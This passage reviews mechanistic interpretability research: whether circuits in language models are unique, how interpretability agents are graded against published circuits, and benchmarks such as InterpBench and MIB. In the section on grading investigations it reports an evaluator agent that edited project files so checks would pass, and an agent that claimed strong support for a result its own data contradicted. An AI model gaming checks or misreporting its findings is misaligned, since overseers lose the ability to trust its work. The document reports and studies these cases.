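When they barred all three edges from the search, the IOI circuits averaged only 52.3%, close to guessing. They recovered good circuits by splitting the prompts into two sets according to the order of the names and searching each set separately. But within each set, the answer is always the first name in the sentence or always the second, so a subgraph can succeed without detecting which name repeats. This result is therefore better evidence about two easier tasks than about IOI.

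### The argument from counting

Chen and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect rival circuits. Suppose each edge adds a fixed vector to the model's outputs, so that a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' vectors. Listing the outputs for all prompts gives $D$ numbers. If no entry of any edge's vector is larger than $B$, the sums for circuits of $s$ edges fit into a grid of boxes of width $\delta$, and the number of boxes is at most

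$$K = \left(\left\lceil \frac{2sB}{\delta} \right\rceil + 1\right)^{D}$$

A model with $E$ edges has $\binom{E}{s}$ circuits with $s$ edges. We can divide the possible outputs into $K$ boxes so that outputs in the same box differ by at most $\delta$. If there are more than $K$ circuits, at least two must fall into the same box. With enough circuits per box, some pair in the same box must also have little overlap. When the model prefers an answer by a wide enough margin, a small difference in the logits cannot change it, so the two circuits give the same answers.

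The weakest premise is that effects add up, which is false for the heads in the IOI circuit. The counting also proves only that two circuits resemble each other, and assumes that they resemble the full model. Finally, the guarantee holds only when there are more circuits than boxes, which stops being true after relatively few prompts. At the level of detail in the proof, GPT-2 small has 12 × 13 = 156 edges, and so fewer than $2^{156}$ circuits of any one size. Following the logits of two names over 100 prompts makes $D = 200$, and the formula then gives at least $2^{200}$ boxes. The finer graph in the experiments has many more circuits, but the argument still only explains how rivals could arise and doesn't prove that GPT-2 small has them.

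### Different edges, same behaviour

Two circuits with different edges may still carry out the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, which shares a researcher, Jingcheng Niu, with the previous study, tested this by changing the words in a task but not its rule. Each prompt contains five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and the same five words again, and the model has to continue with the target. Four sets of prompts used words of different frequency in the training data, from rare to common, and a fifth set was mixed. Using three separate draws of prompts for each set, ACDC found 75 circuits in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

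Circuits from different sets had different edges, and those for rare words were usually larger, which could suggest that the models process rare and common words differently. To test this, the researchers started with the edges found for all five sets, added those found for only one, and measured how much accuracy rose on that set and on the others.

| Model | Overlap, same set | Overlap, different sets | Gain on own set | Gain on other sets |
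|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 80% | 76% | 12 points | 10 points |
| Pythia-160M | 59% | 56% | 30 points | 28 points |
| Pythia-410M | 45% | 43% | 45 points | 43 points |
| Pythia-1B | 48% | 47% | 51 points | 49 points |
| Pythia-1.4B | 39% | 37% | 76 points | 73 points |

Edges that seemed to be for rare words helped almost as much with common ones. Most of the variation between circuits was also unrelated to word frequency, because repeated searches on the same set differed nearly as much as searches on different sets. Edges found for at least three of the five sets recovered 99% or more of the remaining accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters. In the same models, copying the residual stream at the last position from a prompt in one set into a prompt from another made the model give the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time.

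To check that these tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained ten small transformers to follow a cue at the start of the prompt. One cue meant copying a word from the prompt, and the other meant answering from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules, and in six of those, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and the table on MLPs. In these six, circuits for the same rule shared 79% of their edges and worked on each other's prompts, while circuits for different rules shared 21%, and the edges specific to one rule did not help on the other.

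A second task, subject-verb agreement, mostly repeated the main result, though in one model circuits did slightly better on their own set. In models with at least 160 million parameters, pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 78% to 93% of prompts. This is weaker support for the main result than it looks, because the circuits' average accuracies were between 88% and 96%, so pairs with unrelated errors would match about 79% to 92% of the time. Transfer between sets was also uneven. In Pythia-1.4B, rare-word circuits scored 92% on common words, but common-word circuits scored only 72% on rare ones.

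### Testing nodes or edges

The same study shows that testing circuits in less detail can hide such differences. An edge-level test keeps only the selected edges intact. A looser test, called source-level evaluation, also keeps every other outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge. For example, if a circuit contains one edge from a head to the output, the looser test also lets that head feed every later component.

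In Pythia-1.4B, the edges common to all five sets reached an accuracy of about 12% in the edge-level test and about 97% in the looser one. The 97% is higher than the 88% that the complete circuits averaged in the edge-level test. An incomplete circuit can therefore pass the looser test because of connections that the search did not select. Ablating whole heads can also understate a circuit's performance, since the published IOI circuit scored higher when Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead.

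Overlap also depends on whether it is measured in edges or nodes. The two IOI subgraphs that Chen and colleagues found share 4.1% of their edges but 64.2% of their nodes. They contain 68% and 73% of the model's nodes, so two random sets of those sizes would overlap by about 54%. Scoring by nodes would make the subgraphs look closely related, mostly because each covers much of the network.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole components overlapped even for unrelated tasks, such as addition and the reasoning benchmark ARC, while circuits made of neurons were specific to their task. Sharing an attention head therefore does not show that two circuits use the same algorithm.

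### Neuron groups that change an answer

The question of uniqueness also arises for neurons. The interpretability company Goodfire removed 18 neurons related to *The Lion King* from a large Qwen model, which changed its answer to a riddle from "Scar" to "Simba". In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how many neurons such a change needs and whether other neurons could produce it. The study used smaller models and different neurons from Goodfire's.

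The questions had two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). This made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", in 10 of 11 questions for both Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B, and in 8 of 10 for Gemma-3-1B. Replacing the activations of random neurons never had this effect.

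A group of 12 neurons has 4,096 subsets, and Yavuz tested all of them. Often a few neurons were enough to change the answer. In some cases where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it too. This happened in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen, 7 of 10 for Llama and 7 of 8 for Gemma. It was more common when the model's original preference was weak (below 4 logits), at 13 of 15 cases, than when it was stronger, at 4 of 13. Yavuz chose the 4-logit cut-off after seeing some of the data and calls this finding exploratory.

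This pattern can arise simply because the neurons' effects add up. If the right answer leads by 2.5 logits and each neuron can reduce that lead by 1, any three neurons can change the answer, and 12 neurons contain four separate groups of three. The neurons' effects were in fact roughly additive. This differs from the non-uniqueness in IOI, where the subgraphs of Chen and colleagues can each produce an answer. Yavuz's subsets can each overturn an answer, but that does not make them spare copies of a mechanism.

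A separate experiment by Yavuz shows how easily a group of neurons can look meaningful. In Qwen3-0.6B, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct capital city by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the activations of the same 12 neurons with their values from questions about other capitals had almost no effect. Their activations barely changed between questions, so the experiment gave no evidence that they carried information about any particular city.

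### One computation or several?

Whether rival circuits perform the same computation seems to depend on what varies between them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* varied only the words in a copying task, and copying requires the same rule for every word. The paper acknowledges that this task has only one mechanism. That made the task useful for showing that circuits with different edges can perform the same computation, but the result is little evidence about tasks that a model could solve in several ways.

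IOI may involve more than one mechanism. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for different variants of the same task. It used 600 prompts per variant to find each circuit and 200 others to test it. Circuits found on one variant often failed on another. In all three models, there were pairs of IOI variants for which neither variant's circuit could explain the model's behaviour on the other. The paper presents this as its strongest evidence that one task can involve different mechanisms.

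Alternatively, each search may have kept only the edges needed for its own prompts and dropped others that the model always uses. The circuits came from EAP-IG and had a fixed size, so a failure could reflect what the search left out. The word-frequency study suggests a way to distinguish the two explanations by combining circuits from several variants and testing whether their common edges are enough for all the variants.

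Other evidence on IOI is also mixed. Mahale's circuits agreed on individual prompts hardly more than chance, but many of them were poor circuits or came from different ablations. Franco and colleagues, cited in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found that different IOI templates lead to different groups of circuits in GPT-2 small, and that a name mover can carry different signals on different templates while doing the same general job. This is one mechanism if described as "find the names, discard the repeated one", but several if described by the signals between heads.

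### Does the intact model use the alternatives?

A search that tries enough subgraphs may find one that does the task differently from the full model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that interpretability methods, including causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish.

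Chen and colleagues argue that their subgraphs are real alternatives that are active during normal operation, unlike backup heads, which take over after an ablation. Their measurements cast doubt on this. When they removed the first IOI subgraph from the model, accuracy fell to 46.2%, about the same as guessing, even though the rest of the model still contained 1,193 of the 1,289 edges in the second subgraph. If GPT-2 small had two independent routes to the answer, removing one should have left the other working.

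Either the 96 shared edges are essential to both subgraphs, or the second subgraph works only when the rest of the model is switched off. The three-edge circuit suggests that both could be true, because it depends on a few edges that the search needed and gets the answer from a head that works against that answer in the intact model.

This objection does not undermine all the evidence. The 75 circuits in the word-frequency study came from a search that did not reward differences between circuits, and each outperformed 100 random circuits of the same size. Removing any one circuit reduced accuracy to 0.44% or less, so the models depend on its edges as a group. Still, the researchers claim only that repeated searches give different results and that several small subgraphs can perform the same task. They say that showing several independent pathways in the model itself would require targeted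 ablation of multiple circuits.

### What low overlap with a reference means

If the different circuits found for a task are versions of one computation, low edge overlap mostly reflects which of several interchangeable edges each search kept. Two ACDC runs on the same kind of prompt in Pythia-1.4B shared only 39% of their edges, so it would be unreasonable to expect much more overlap between an automatically discovered circuit and one that people assembled by a different procedure. The edges that nearly every run returns are a better standard for judging a discovery method. A method that misses those edges has probably missed part of the computation, but any others it adds may be interchangeable alternatives.

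If the rival circuits perform different computations, the reference may be correct but cover only one of them, or only one kind of prompt. A method could then score low because it found a mechanism nobody had described. Measuring overlap with the reference could also favor the wrong circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* showed that searching on a mixture of two tasks can merge their mechanisms into one circuit. A merged circuit that includes the reference would have higher recall than a circuit containing only the other mechanism.

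Low overlap is a useful warning when the search has found something the intact model does not use, but it is not a reliable one, because the score cannot distinguish this case from the other two. A match with the reference can also mean little. The only attention head in the three-edge IOI circuit, 10.7, is one of the 26 published heads, so a score based on heads would give the circuit perfect precision, even though the head probably produces the answer in a way that the published circuit does not describe.

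## Can language models that explain circuits be graded against human explanations?

Overlap with a published circuit shows whether a method picks the same heads, but not what those heads do. Wang and colleagues needed a long series of experiments to conclude that head 9.9 moves names. Researchers now give this work to agents, which are language models that can run experiments and use the results to choose the next one. The agents' explanations then have to be graded, and the obvious way is to compare them with the published ones.

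### Convincing people and being true of the model

The main objection to such a key predates the agents. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities of an explanation. Plausibility is how convincing it is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output. This sense of faithfulness is broader than the faithfulness of a circuit. In their example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will rely on reasoning that the model never used.

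Jacovi and Goldberg want to keep human judgement out of tests of faithfulness. Anyone who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Answers that people supply in advance have the same problem, because they reflect what people think the model should do.

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, tested how far a model can depart from human reasoning. They trained a model to answer multiple-choice questions about short texts, then replaced the questions with blanks. The model kept its original answer 64.0% of the time. A person picking out the important words would include the question, so an explanation that left the question out would score lower against the human one, even where it described the model correctly.

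Ju and colleagues still see some value in agreement with human explanations, because if a method never had access to them, any similarity presumably comes from the model under study. That condition is a problem for language models trained on the papers that published those explanations.

A published circuit is a better standard for grading explanations than words marked by people, because researchers found it by intervening in the model rather than relying on intuition. But someone still had to summarise the results as a label such as "name mover", and another careful person might have chosen a different label.

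### An agent that explains one component at a time

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Tal Haklay and colleagues (2026) built an agent on the language model Claude Opus 4.1 and compared its explanations of six circuits with the published ones.

| Task | Model | What the model has to do | Published groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | Name the person who receives something | 6 |
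| IOI | Pythia-160M | The same | 7 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | Give an end year later than the start year | 2 |
| Acronyms | GPT-2 small | Add the last letter of a three-letter acronym | 3 |
| Coloured objects | GPT-2 XL | Give the colour of one of several listed objects | 3 |
| Entity tracking | LLaMA-7B | Recall which object is in a given box | 4 |

The agent is given the circuit's components and has to explain them one at a time. It can plot a head's attention, patch in a component's output from another prompt, or apply the logit lens, which converts a component's output into scores for possible next tokens. It starts with some attention and logit lens results. After each round of experiments, it proposes two to five hypotheses and designs tests to choose between them. It must run patching experiments before writing a short description of the component. A separate prompt then groups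 all the components by function.

For comparison, a one-shot system writes its explanation from experimental results in a single step, so it cannot revise a hypothesis. Another language model, GPT-5, judges the output. One measure of accuracy is whether a component's description matches its published function, and another is whether the component is placed in its published group. In these comparisons, the agent looked competitive with the human experts.

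In the run on head 9.9, the agent saw that the head attends mostly to the person who is not giving anything. When Gregory is the giver, for example, its attention weight on "Joseph" is 0.81. The agent tested other verbs and sentences about companies, and concluded that the head identifies human recipients. In the published account, head 9.9 copies whichever name it attends to, and the S-inhibition heads steer its attention away from the giver. The agent's description attributes to one head a function that the circuit divides between two classes of heads. A judge could reasonably accept the description because it predicts the right name, or reject it because it misses this division.

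### Published labels can be wrong or partial

When an agent disagrees with the published label, the label may be wrong. In the IOI circuit that *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) gives for Pythia-160M, head 2.6 is the only member of the "previous token" group. Haklay and colleagues found that this head attends most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. An agent that gave the head another function would lose marks for a defensible answer.

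The entity-tracking circuit has the same problem on a larger scale. Its largest group contains 40 "value fetcher" heads, which supposedly attend to the right object and copy it to the output. Haklay and colleagues checked each head on 500 prompts. Only 12 of the 40 attended most strongly to the right object more than half the time, and head 14.13 attended most strongly to it in 2% of cases. For head 24.5, the logit lens ranked a wrong object first in 66% of cases.

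These figures show that a single sentence cannot describe all 40 heads. They do not prove that the group is wrong, because a head that rarely attends most to the right object could still contribute to a joint effect. The groups also overlap. Head 11.23 belongs to three of the four published groups, so an answer key that allowed only one group per head would have to choose arbitrarily.

The reference for IOI in GPT-2 small is also incomplete. It lists 18 heads in six classes but omits the eight backup name movers, so an agent can score well without discovering self-repair.

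### A right answer can come from a bad investigation

Comparing final explanations also leaves out how the agent reached them. Haklay and colleagues regard the agent's ability to test and revise its ideas as its main advantage over the one-shot system, but their accuracy measures don't score it.

A later experiment shows that this blind spot matters. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, compared their own agent, HyVE, with the general-purpose coding agent Claude Code on 31 small circuits. HyVE follows a fixed procedure, planning an intervention to test each hypothesis. The two agents identified the circuit's purpose equally often, about 77% of the time. But Claude Code intervened in the network in only 15 of the 31 cases. In 12 it relied on observation, and in the other four it inferred the task from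 example inputs and outputs without loading the model.

One remedy is to grade the investigation as well as the answer. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an evaluator that reads a project's plan, code and report, reruns the experiments and completes a checklist. They tested it on 30 interpretability projects by people and by agents. In one, an agent tried to replicate the IOI circuit. Its circuit retained −4.2% of the model's logit difference, so it gave the wrong name a slightly higher logit, yet the agent concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis. A judge who only compared this conclusion with the literature would have marked it correct. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent remembered the published result.

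The evaluator agreed with human experts on more than 80% of the checks. It caught 67 of the 87 failures that the experts found and reported 51 that they had missed. When it could not run code, its agreement with the experts fell to about 45%. Each project had only one human reviewer, and all the reviewers had co-written the paper. In early runs, the evaluator sometimes edited a project's files so that a check would pass, so Bai and colleagues had to restrict its access.

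### Reciting the circuit from memory

Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 to describe the IOI circuit without tools. It listed all 16 heads in the name mover, S-inhibition, duplicate token, previous token and induction classes, with the right functions. Its only error in these lists was adding two extra heads to the duplicate token class. GPT-5, the judge, had also memorized parts of the circuit, though less accurately. It placed two duplicate token heads in the wrong class and credited the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research.

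The explanations rarely show this knowledge. Claude did not mention during its analysis that it recognised the task, and most of its descriptions used different terms from the original paper, although the one-shot system's description of head 9.9 contained the phrase "name mover". Neither system reproduced the published findings perfectly, even though the model behind both could recite them.

Informed guessing is harder to rule out than recall. When the researchers asked about the entity-tracking circuit, Claude always said it did not know the findings. It then outlined how such a circuit would have to work, which broadly matched the published account. Few circuits have been analysed in detail, and similar roles recur across them, so a model that knows the field can often guess a head's function from the task alone.

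To find out how much the systems depend on evidence, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results of the IOI experiments. They shuffled the numbers that each tool returned and mixed the shuffled version with the original:

$$(1 - \alpha)\cdot\text{original} + \alpha\cdot\text{shuffled}$$

At noise level $\alpha = 0$ the system receives the true results, and at $\alpha = 1$ it receives only shuffled ones. Both systems were run at seven noise levels with three random seeds. Accuracy hardly changed at lower levels and dropped substantially above 0.7.

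The drop shows that the systems were not simply reciting the published roles. Even at full noise, they could see the IOI prompts and each head's number, which would have been enough to recall those roles. But the drop does not settle how much memory contributes, because the stability at lower noise has two explanations. Suppose a head puts 0.8 of its attention on "Mary". At $\alpha = 0.5$, "Mary" still has about 0.4, and some random token also has about 0.4. If the random token differs from prompt to prompt while the recipient's name stands out every time, a system can recover the pattern from the data alone. A system that remembers the circuit needs only a faint trace of the pattern to confirm the role it recalls.

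The drop at high noise is similarly ambiguous. The agent has instructions to base its conclusions only on experimental results, so a model that remembers the circuit may still follow misleading evidence. In a normal run, the model could use both memory and evidence, and adding noise does not separate their effects.

Replication is still used as a test. In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) judge how reliably their research agent runs experiments by having it reproduce 16 published papers. A circuit that nobody has written about would be a cleaner test of reasoning, but there would be no human explanation to compare against.

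### Swapping the weights of two heads

Haklay and colleagues propose a score that needs no published explanation. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's behaviour. The researchers swap the query and key weights, which control where a head attends, separately from the value and output weights, and measure how far the model's next-token predictions move, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), a symmetric measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The distance between two heads, averaged over 40 prompts, is

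$$\text{dist}(h_1, h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}(h_1, h_2)} + \sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}(h_1, h_2)}\right)$$

where $KQ$ stands for the swap of query and key weights and $OV$ for the swap of value and output weights.

A standard measure called the silhouette score then grades the grouping. For each head, let $a$ be its average distance to the other heads in its group and $b$ its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group:

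$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

A head with $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.5$ scores 0.6. A negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own. The table gives the average score over all heads for each grouping. The last column is the Kendall rank correlation between this average and agreement with the published groups, where 1 means both measures rank the groupings identically.

| Circuit | Random | Published | Agent, mean (best) | One-shot, mean (best) | Correlation |
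|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 (0.12) | −0.08 (0.21) | 0.739 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 (0.15) | 0.00 (0.09) | 0.034 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 (0.30) | 0.00 (0.30) | 0.506 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 (0.05) | 0.02 (0.06) | 0.318 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 (−0.09) | −0.09 (−0.08) | 0.378 |

(Greater-than is missing, probably because all the attention heads in that circuit belong to one group.)

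The published groups score higher than random ones on every circuit, so the score measures something real. But their highest score is 0.21 out of 1, and they score almost zero on coloured objects. The agent's average is higher than the one-shot system's on the two IOI circuits and lower on the other three, so this measure shows no clear benefit from letting the model design its own experiments. On three circuits, the best run of at least one system scored higher than the published groups. Picking the best of several runs favours lucky results, but these cases are a further reason not to treat the published grouping as the only correct one.

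The weak correlation for Pythia ($p = 0.81$) could mean either that the swap score is unreliable for that circuit or that the published groups are a poor standard there. This circuit includes the doubtful label for head 2.6, and four of its seven groups contain only one head, which leaves no other member to compare that head with. The correlation was meant to validate the swap score, but it compares the score with the labels that the score is supposed to replace.

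Even a reliable swap score would measure only how heads are grouped, so a system that put the three name movers together but called them punctuation detectors would lose no points. Backup heads might also distort the distances by compensating when a swap disables a head, which would make two unlike heads seem interchangeable. Haklay and colleagues call the method a proof of concept and acknowledge that it does not address every pitfall.

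Any replacement of this kind also risks another trap that Ju and colleagues describe, which is grading one interpretability method by another. They compared three methods for scoring the importance of words, using tests that deleted words, replaced them or blanked them out. Each method came first under the test that most resembled its own procedure. A score based on swapping weights could likewise favour explanations from similar interventions.

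### Later evaluations of agents

Khan and colleagues cite memorisation as a reason to avoid famous circuits, and they left two IOI circuits out of their benchmark because an agent might remember the answer. The benchmark contains 84 small transformers trained to follow known programs, so the role of each of the 163 components is known from the program rather than from anyone's interpretation. An agent has to assign one of five role tags to each component, describe its function, and work out the task of the whole circuit. Two language models grade the descriptions and the tasks, and the lower of their scores counts. On a sample of 17 components, their grades agreed well with those of human raters.

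Khan and colleagues also tested HyVE on a circuit in Llama-3-8B that adds three numbers. The paper describing this circuit came out after the training cut-offs that developers reported for the three commercial models, so those models are unlikely to have recalled it from training. For this test, the researchers determined the reference roles themselves through interventions, and three people rated the descriptions.

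| Model behind HyVE | Tags correct | Description score (0 to 1) | Tasks correct | Llama components explained correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 8 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 1 of 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | not tested |

The tag scores look better than they are, because 72 of the 163 components have the same tag, so always guessing it would score 44%. The last column is more worrying, because Gemini had the best descriptions on the benchmark but the worst on the Llama circuit. There it mistook components whose output only correlates with the answer for components that cause it. Ten components in one circuit are weak evidence, but they suggest that success on small artificial networks may not carry over to a naturally trained model.

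Human explanations can also be scored alongside a model's instead of being treated as the correct answer. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had a language model group and label the internal features active on a prompt, a job that can take a researcher an hour or two per graph. They ran the same automated tests on the model's groups and the human ones, without checking whether the two matched. A judge asked to pick which of ten features belonged to a labelled group succeeded 81% of the time with the model's groups and 67% with the human ones. *ADAG* (2026) avoids human labels and keeps whichever description lets a second model best predict the measured scores.

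A label can score well on these tests by fitting the members of a group, even if it doesn't explain what the group does. On arithmetic prompts, Patel and colleagues found their labels too coarse to capture the structure that earlier work had established.

In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of success for single features, not circuits. Ten agents searched a dictionary of 131,072 features in a Gemma model for the one that best represented a given concept, and the researchers compared their choices with those of experts. The best agent came close to the experts on how well the feature distinguished texts about the concept from other texts, scoring 92.91 against their 98.92, but fell well short on how strongly the feature pushed the model's output towards the concept, scoring 31.47 against 57.75.

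## What can be used instead of a hand-identified circuit?

A hand-identified circuit is a doubtful standard for judging explanations because nobody can check it against the mechanism it describes. Researchers can avoid this problem by building models whose mechanism they already know. They can also judge a circuit without such a standard, by comparing how the model behaves with and without that circuit.

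### Compiling a program into a transformer

Tracr, which produced the compiled model that Miller and colleagues tested, sets a transformer's weights without training. It compiles programs written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, *Tracr*, 2023). An elementwise operation changes the value at each position separately, as an MLP does. A select-aggregate operation picks out some positions and averages their values, as an attention head does.

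The program in that test, which outputs the proportion of "x" characters so far, first marks each "x" with 1 and every other character with 0, then averages the marks up to each position. On the input "xacx", the marks are 1, 0, 0, 1 and the outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Tracr compiles a program like this in six steps:

1. It draws a graph of the program's operations.
2. It lists every value that each variable could take, which is possible because the vocabulary and the input length are finite.
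3. It turns each elementwise operation into an MLP and each select-aggregate operation into an attention head.
4. It assigns these parts to layers, so that each comes after the parts it depends on.
5. It joins them through a residual stream in which every variable has its own set of directions, which no other variable uses.
6. It writes out the weight matrices.

In the compiled model, one MLP computes the marks and one attention head averages them. The other attention layer and the other MLP do nothing, so a discovered circuit that includes either of them is wrong.

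The models gain this clarity by being less realistic. They have no layer normalisation, most of their weights and activations are zero, and they keep their variables separate, whereas trained networks often represent many features in overlapping directions.

### Training a network to contain a chosen circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained the 86 small transformers in *InterpBench* to follow circuits chosen in advance, so that the models would have a known circuit and more natural weights. Eighty-five follow Tracr programs and one follows a simplified version of the IOI circuit. They assign each variable in the program to a component of the network. During training, they change a variable in the program and the matching component in the network in the same way, and penalise the network if its output differs from the program's.

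For example, take the marks from the input "aaaa", which are all 0, and put them into the program's run on "xacx". The program's last output changes from 1/2 to 0. When the researchers patch the matching MLP in the same way, the network must also output 0. Let $P(b \mid V \leftarrow s)$ be the program's output on input $b$ when variable $V$ takes its value from input $s$. Let $N$ be the network, $\pi(V)$ the component assigned to $V$, and $\ell$ a measure of the difference between two outputs. The penalty is

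$$\sum_{b,s} \ell\big(P(b \mid V \leftarrow s),\; N(b \mid \pi(V) \leftarrow s)\big)$$

This penalty alone does not stop other components from influencing the output. Gupta and colleagues therefore added a second one for any component $U$ that has no counterpart in the program. Patching it must leave the correct answer $y_b$ unchanged:

$$\sum_{b,s} \ell\big(y_b,\; N(b \mid U \leftarrow s)\big)$$

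Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 models in their main evaluation until the networks passed both checks on every validation input. In models trained without the second penalty, components outside the intended circuit often affected the output. Adding the penalty left these components with little effect when the researchers replaced their values with averages or values from other inputs, though some still had an effect when set to zero. The researchers acknowledge that the circuits may therefore not be entirely true.

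The benchmark revealed differences between methods that tests against published circuits had not. On the 16 models, ACDC recovered edges clearly better than subnetwork probing on nodes ($p \approx 0.0004$), while the difference between ACDC and EAP-IG was not statistically significant. Plain EAP did poorly, possibly because training to perfect accuracy had left the gradients very small. If so, its poor performance is a side effect of how the researchers made the models, which weakens their argument that a method that fails on these models will also fail on large ones. On several tasks in Llama-3.1 8B, plain EAP later did as well as EAP-IG or better.

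Exact patching of single edges shows the opposite mismatch. *MIB*, the benchmark that scores circuits over a range of sizes, also includes a model trained with a planted IOI circuit. On that model, exact patching had an area under the ROC curve of 0.28, against 0.44 for random scores. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, it had the best distance score of the methods tested. *MIB* suggests that exact patching may have been run on too few examples, but a method's rank on a planted circuit evidently need not match its rank on a natural model.

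Vaidyanathan and colleagues, who measured interactions in the IOI circuit, give a deeper reason for caution. In 99 of the 129 Tracr programs they checked in InterpBench's code repository, the interaction was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. Each variable in these programs has its own directions, so patching one component affects only the operations that read its output. An interaction can arise only if such an operation also reads something else that differs between the two inputs, such as when it compares two counts. In GPT-2 small, by contrast, the interactions of single heads were often larger than their pure effects.

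These measurements cover the compiled programs, not the networks that Gupta and colleagues trained to imitate them, and interactions in the trained networks could be larger. But the training makes backup heads unlikely. If another head compensated whenever a circuit head changed, the network's output would not match the program's, and the first penalty would correct the mismatch. A method could therefore recover every planted circuit and still miss the backup name movers in GPT-2 small.

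Models with known circuits are most useful for catching errors, such as a bug in the code or a method that returns idle components. They can also supply training data. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) trains a graph neural network on labelled circuits from these models and applies it to model-task pairs outside its training data. The paper presents the results as preliminary.

### MIB: scoring a method over many circuit sizes

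MIB uses naturally trained models and, apart from one planted circuit, has no known correct circuit to compare results against. Its circuit track covers IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about coloured objects, and school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC). The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, and the benchmark pairs a model with a task only if the model gets at least 75% of the answers right. Each prompt has a fixed corrupted version, so every method is evaluated with the same ablation. A private test set, which for IOI contains new names and objects, limits how far developers can tune a method to the benchmark.

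A method has to supply circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges upwards. The benchmark measures faithfulness at each size and joins the points with straight lines to approximate a curve. CPR is the area under this curve (higher is better), and CMD is the area between the curve and a perfect match (lower is better). EAP-IG had the best average on both in the original comparison.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of an open competition on the private test set. Nikankin and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Circuit Faithfulness via Better Edge Selection*, discarded edges that help on one sample of the training prompts and hurt on another, then chose a mixture of strongly positive edges and edges with large effects of either sign. Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Ensemble Strategies for Circuit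 Localization Methods*, averaged the scores of three EAP variants and a method that trains a mask. The table gives CMD for some of the pairings.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen | Multiple choice, Qwen | Multiple choice, Llama | ARC easy, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
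| Nikankin and colleagues | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| Mondorf and colleagues | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | not run | not run |

On IOI, the best methods now have CMD scores so close to zero that the metric can hardly separate them. The multiple-choice task in Llama still separates them, and the edge selection that won on IOI did five times worse there than plain EAP. The ensemble had the highest CPR on all three task-model pairs it was entered for, including 2.43 on IOI in GPT-2 small, against 1.85 for EAP-IG. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* has since reported that its own method had the best CMD on three of the five Llama tasks, but it compared the method only with the original baselines.

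A method's CPR and CMD come from two different families of circuits, because the benchmark ranks the edges differently for the two scores, as Nikankin and colleagues point out. This is how EAP-IG can have a CPR of 1.85 and a CMD of 0.03 on the same task. If a single set of circuits had a CPR of 1.85, its curve would lie above the perfect match by an average of at least 0.85, so its CMD could not be below 0.85.

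### Does the benchmark favour small circuits?

MIB favours, by design, methods that recover the behaviour with few edges. This assumes that a small part of the model does the task. If the computation is spread over a third of the network, every method will score badly, and it will be unclear from the scores whether the methods or the assumption is at fault. A small circuit can also match the model by a shortcut and outscore a larger circuit that is closer to the real mechanism. The three-edge IOI circuit, for example, probably answers by penalising repeated words. MIB also counts a head as all of its outgoing edges, which makes a circuit described as a list of heads look large and puts it at a further disadvantage.

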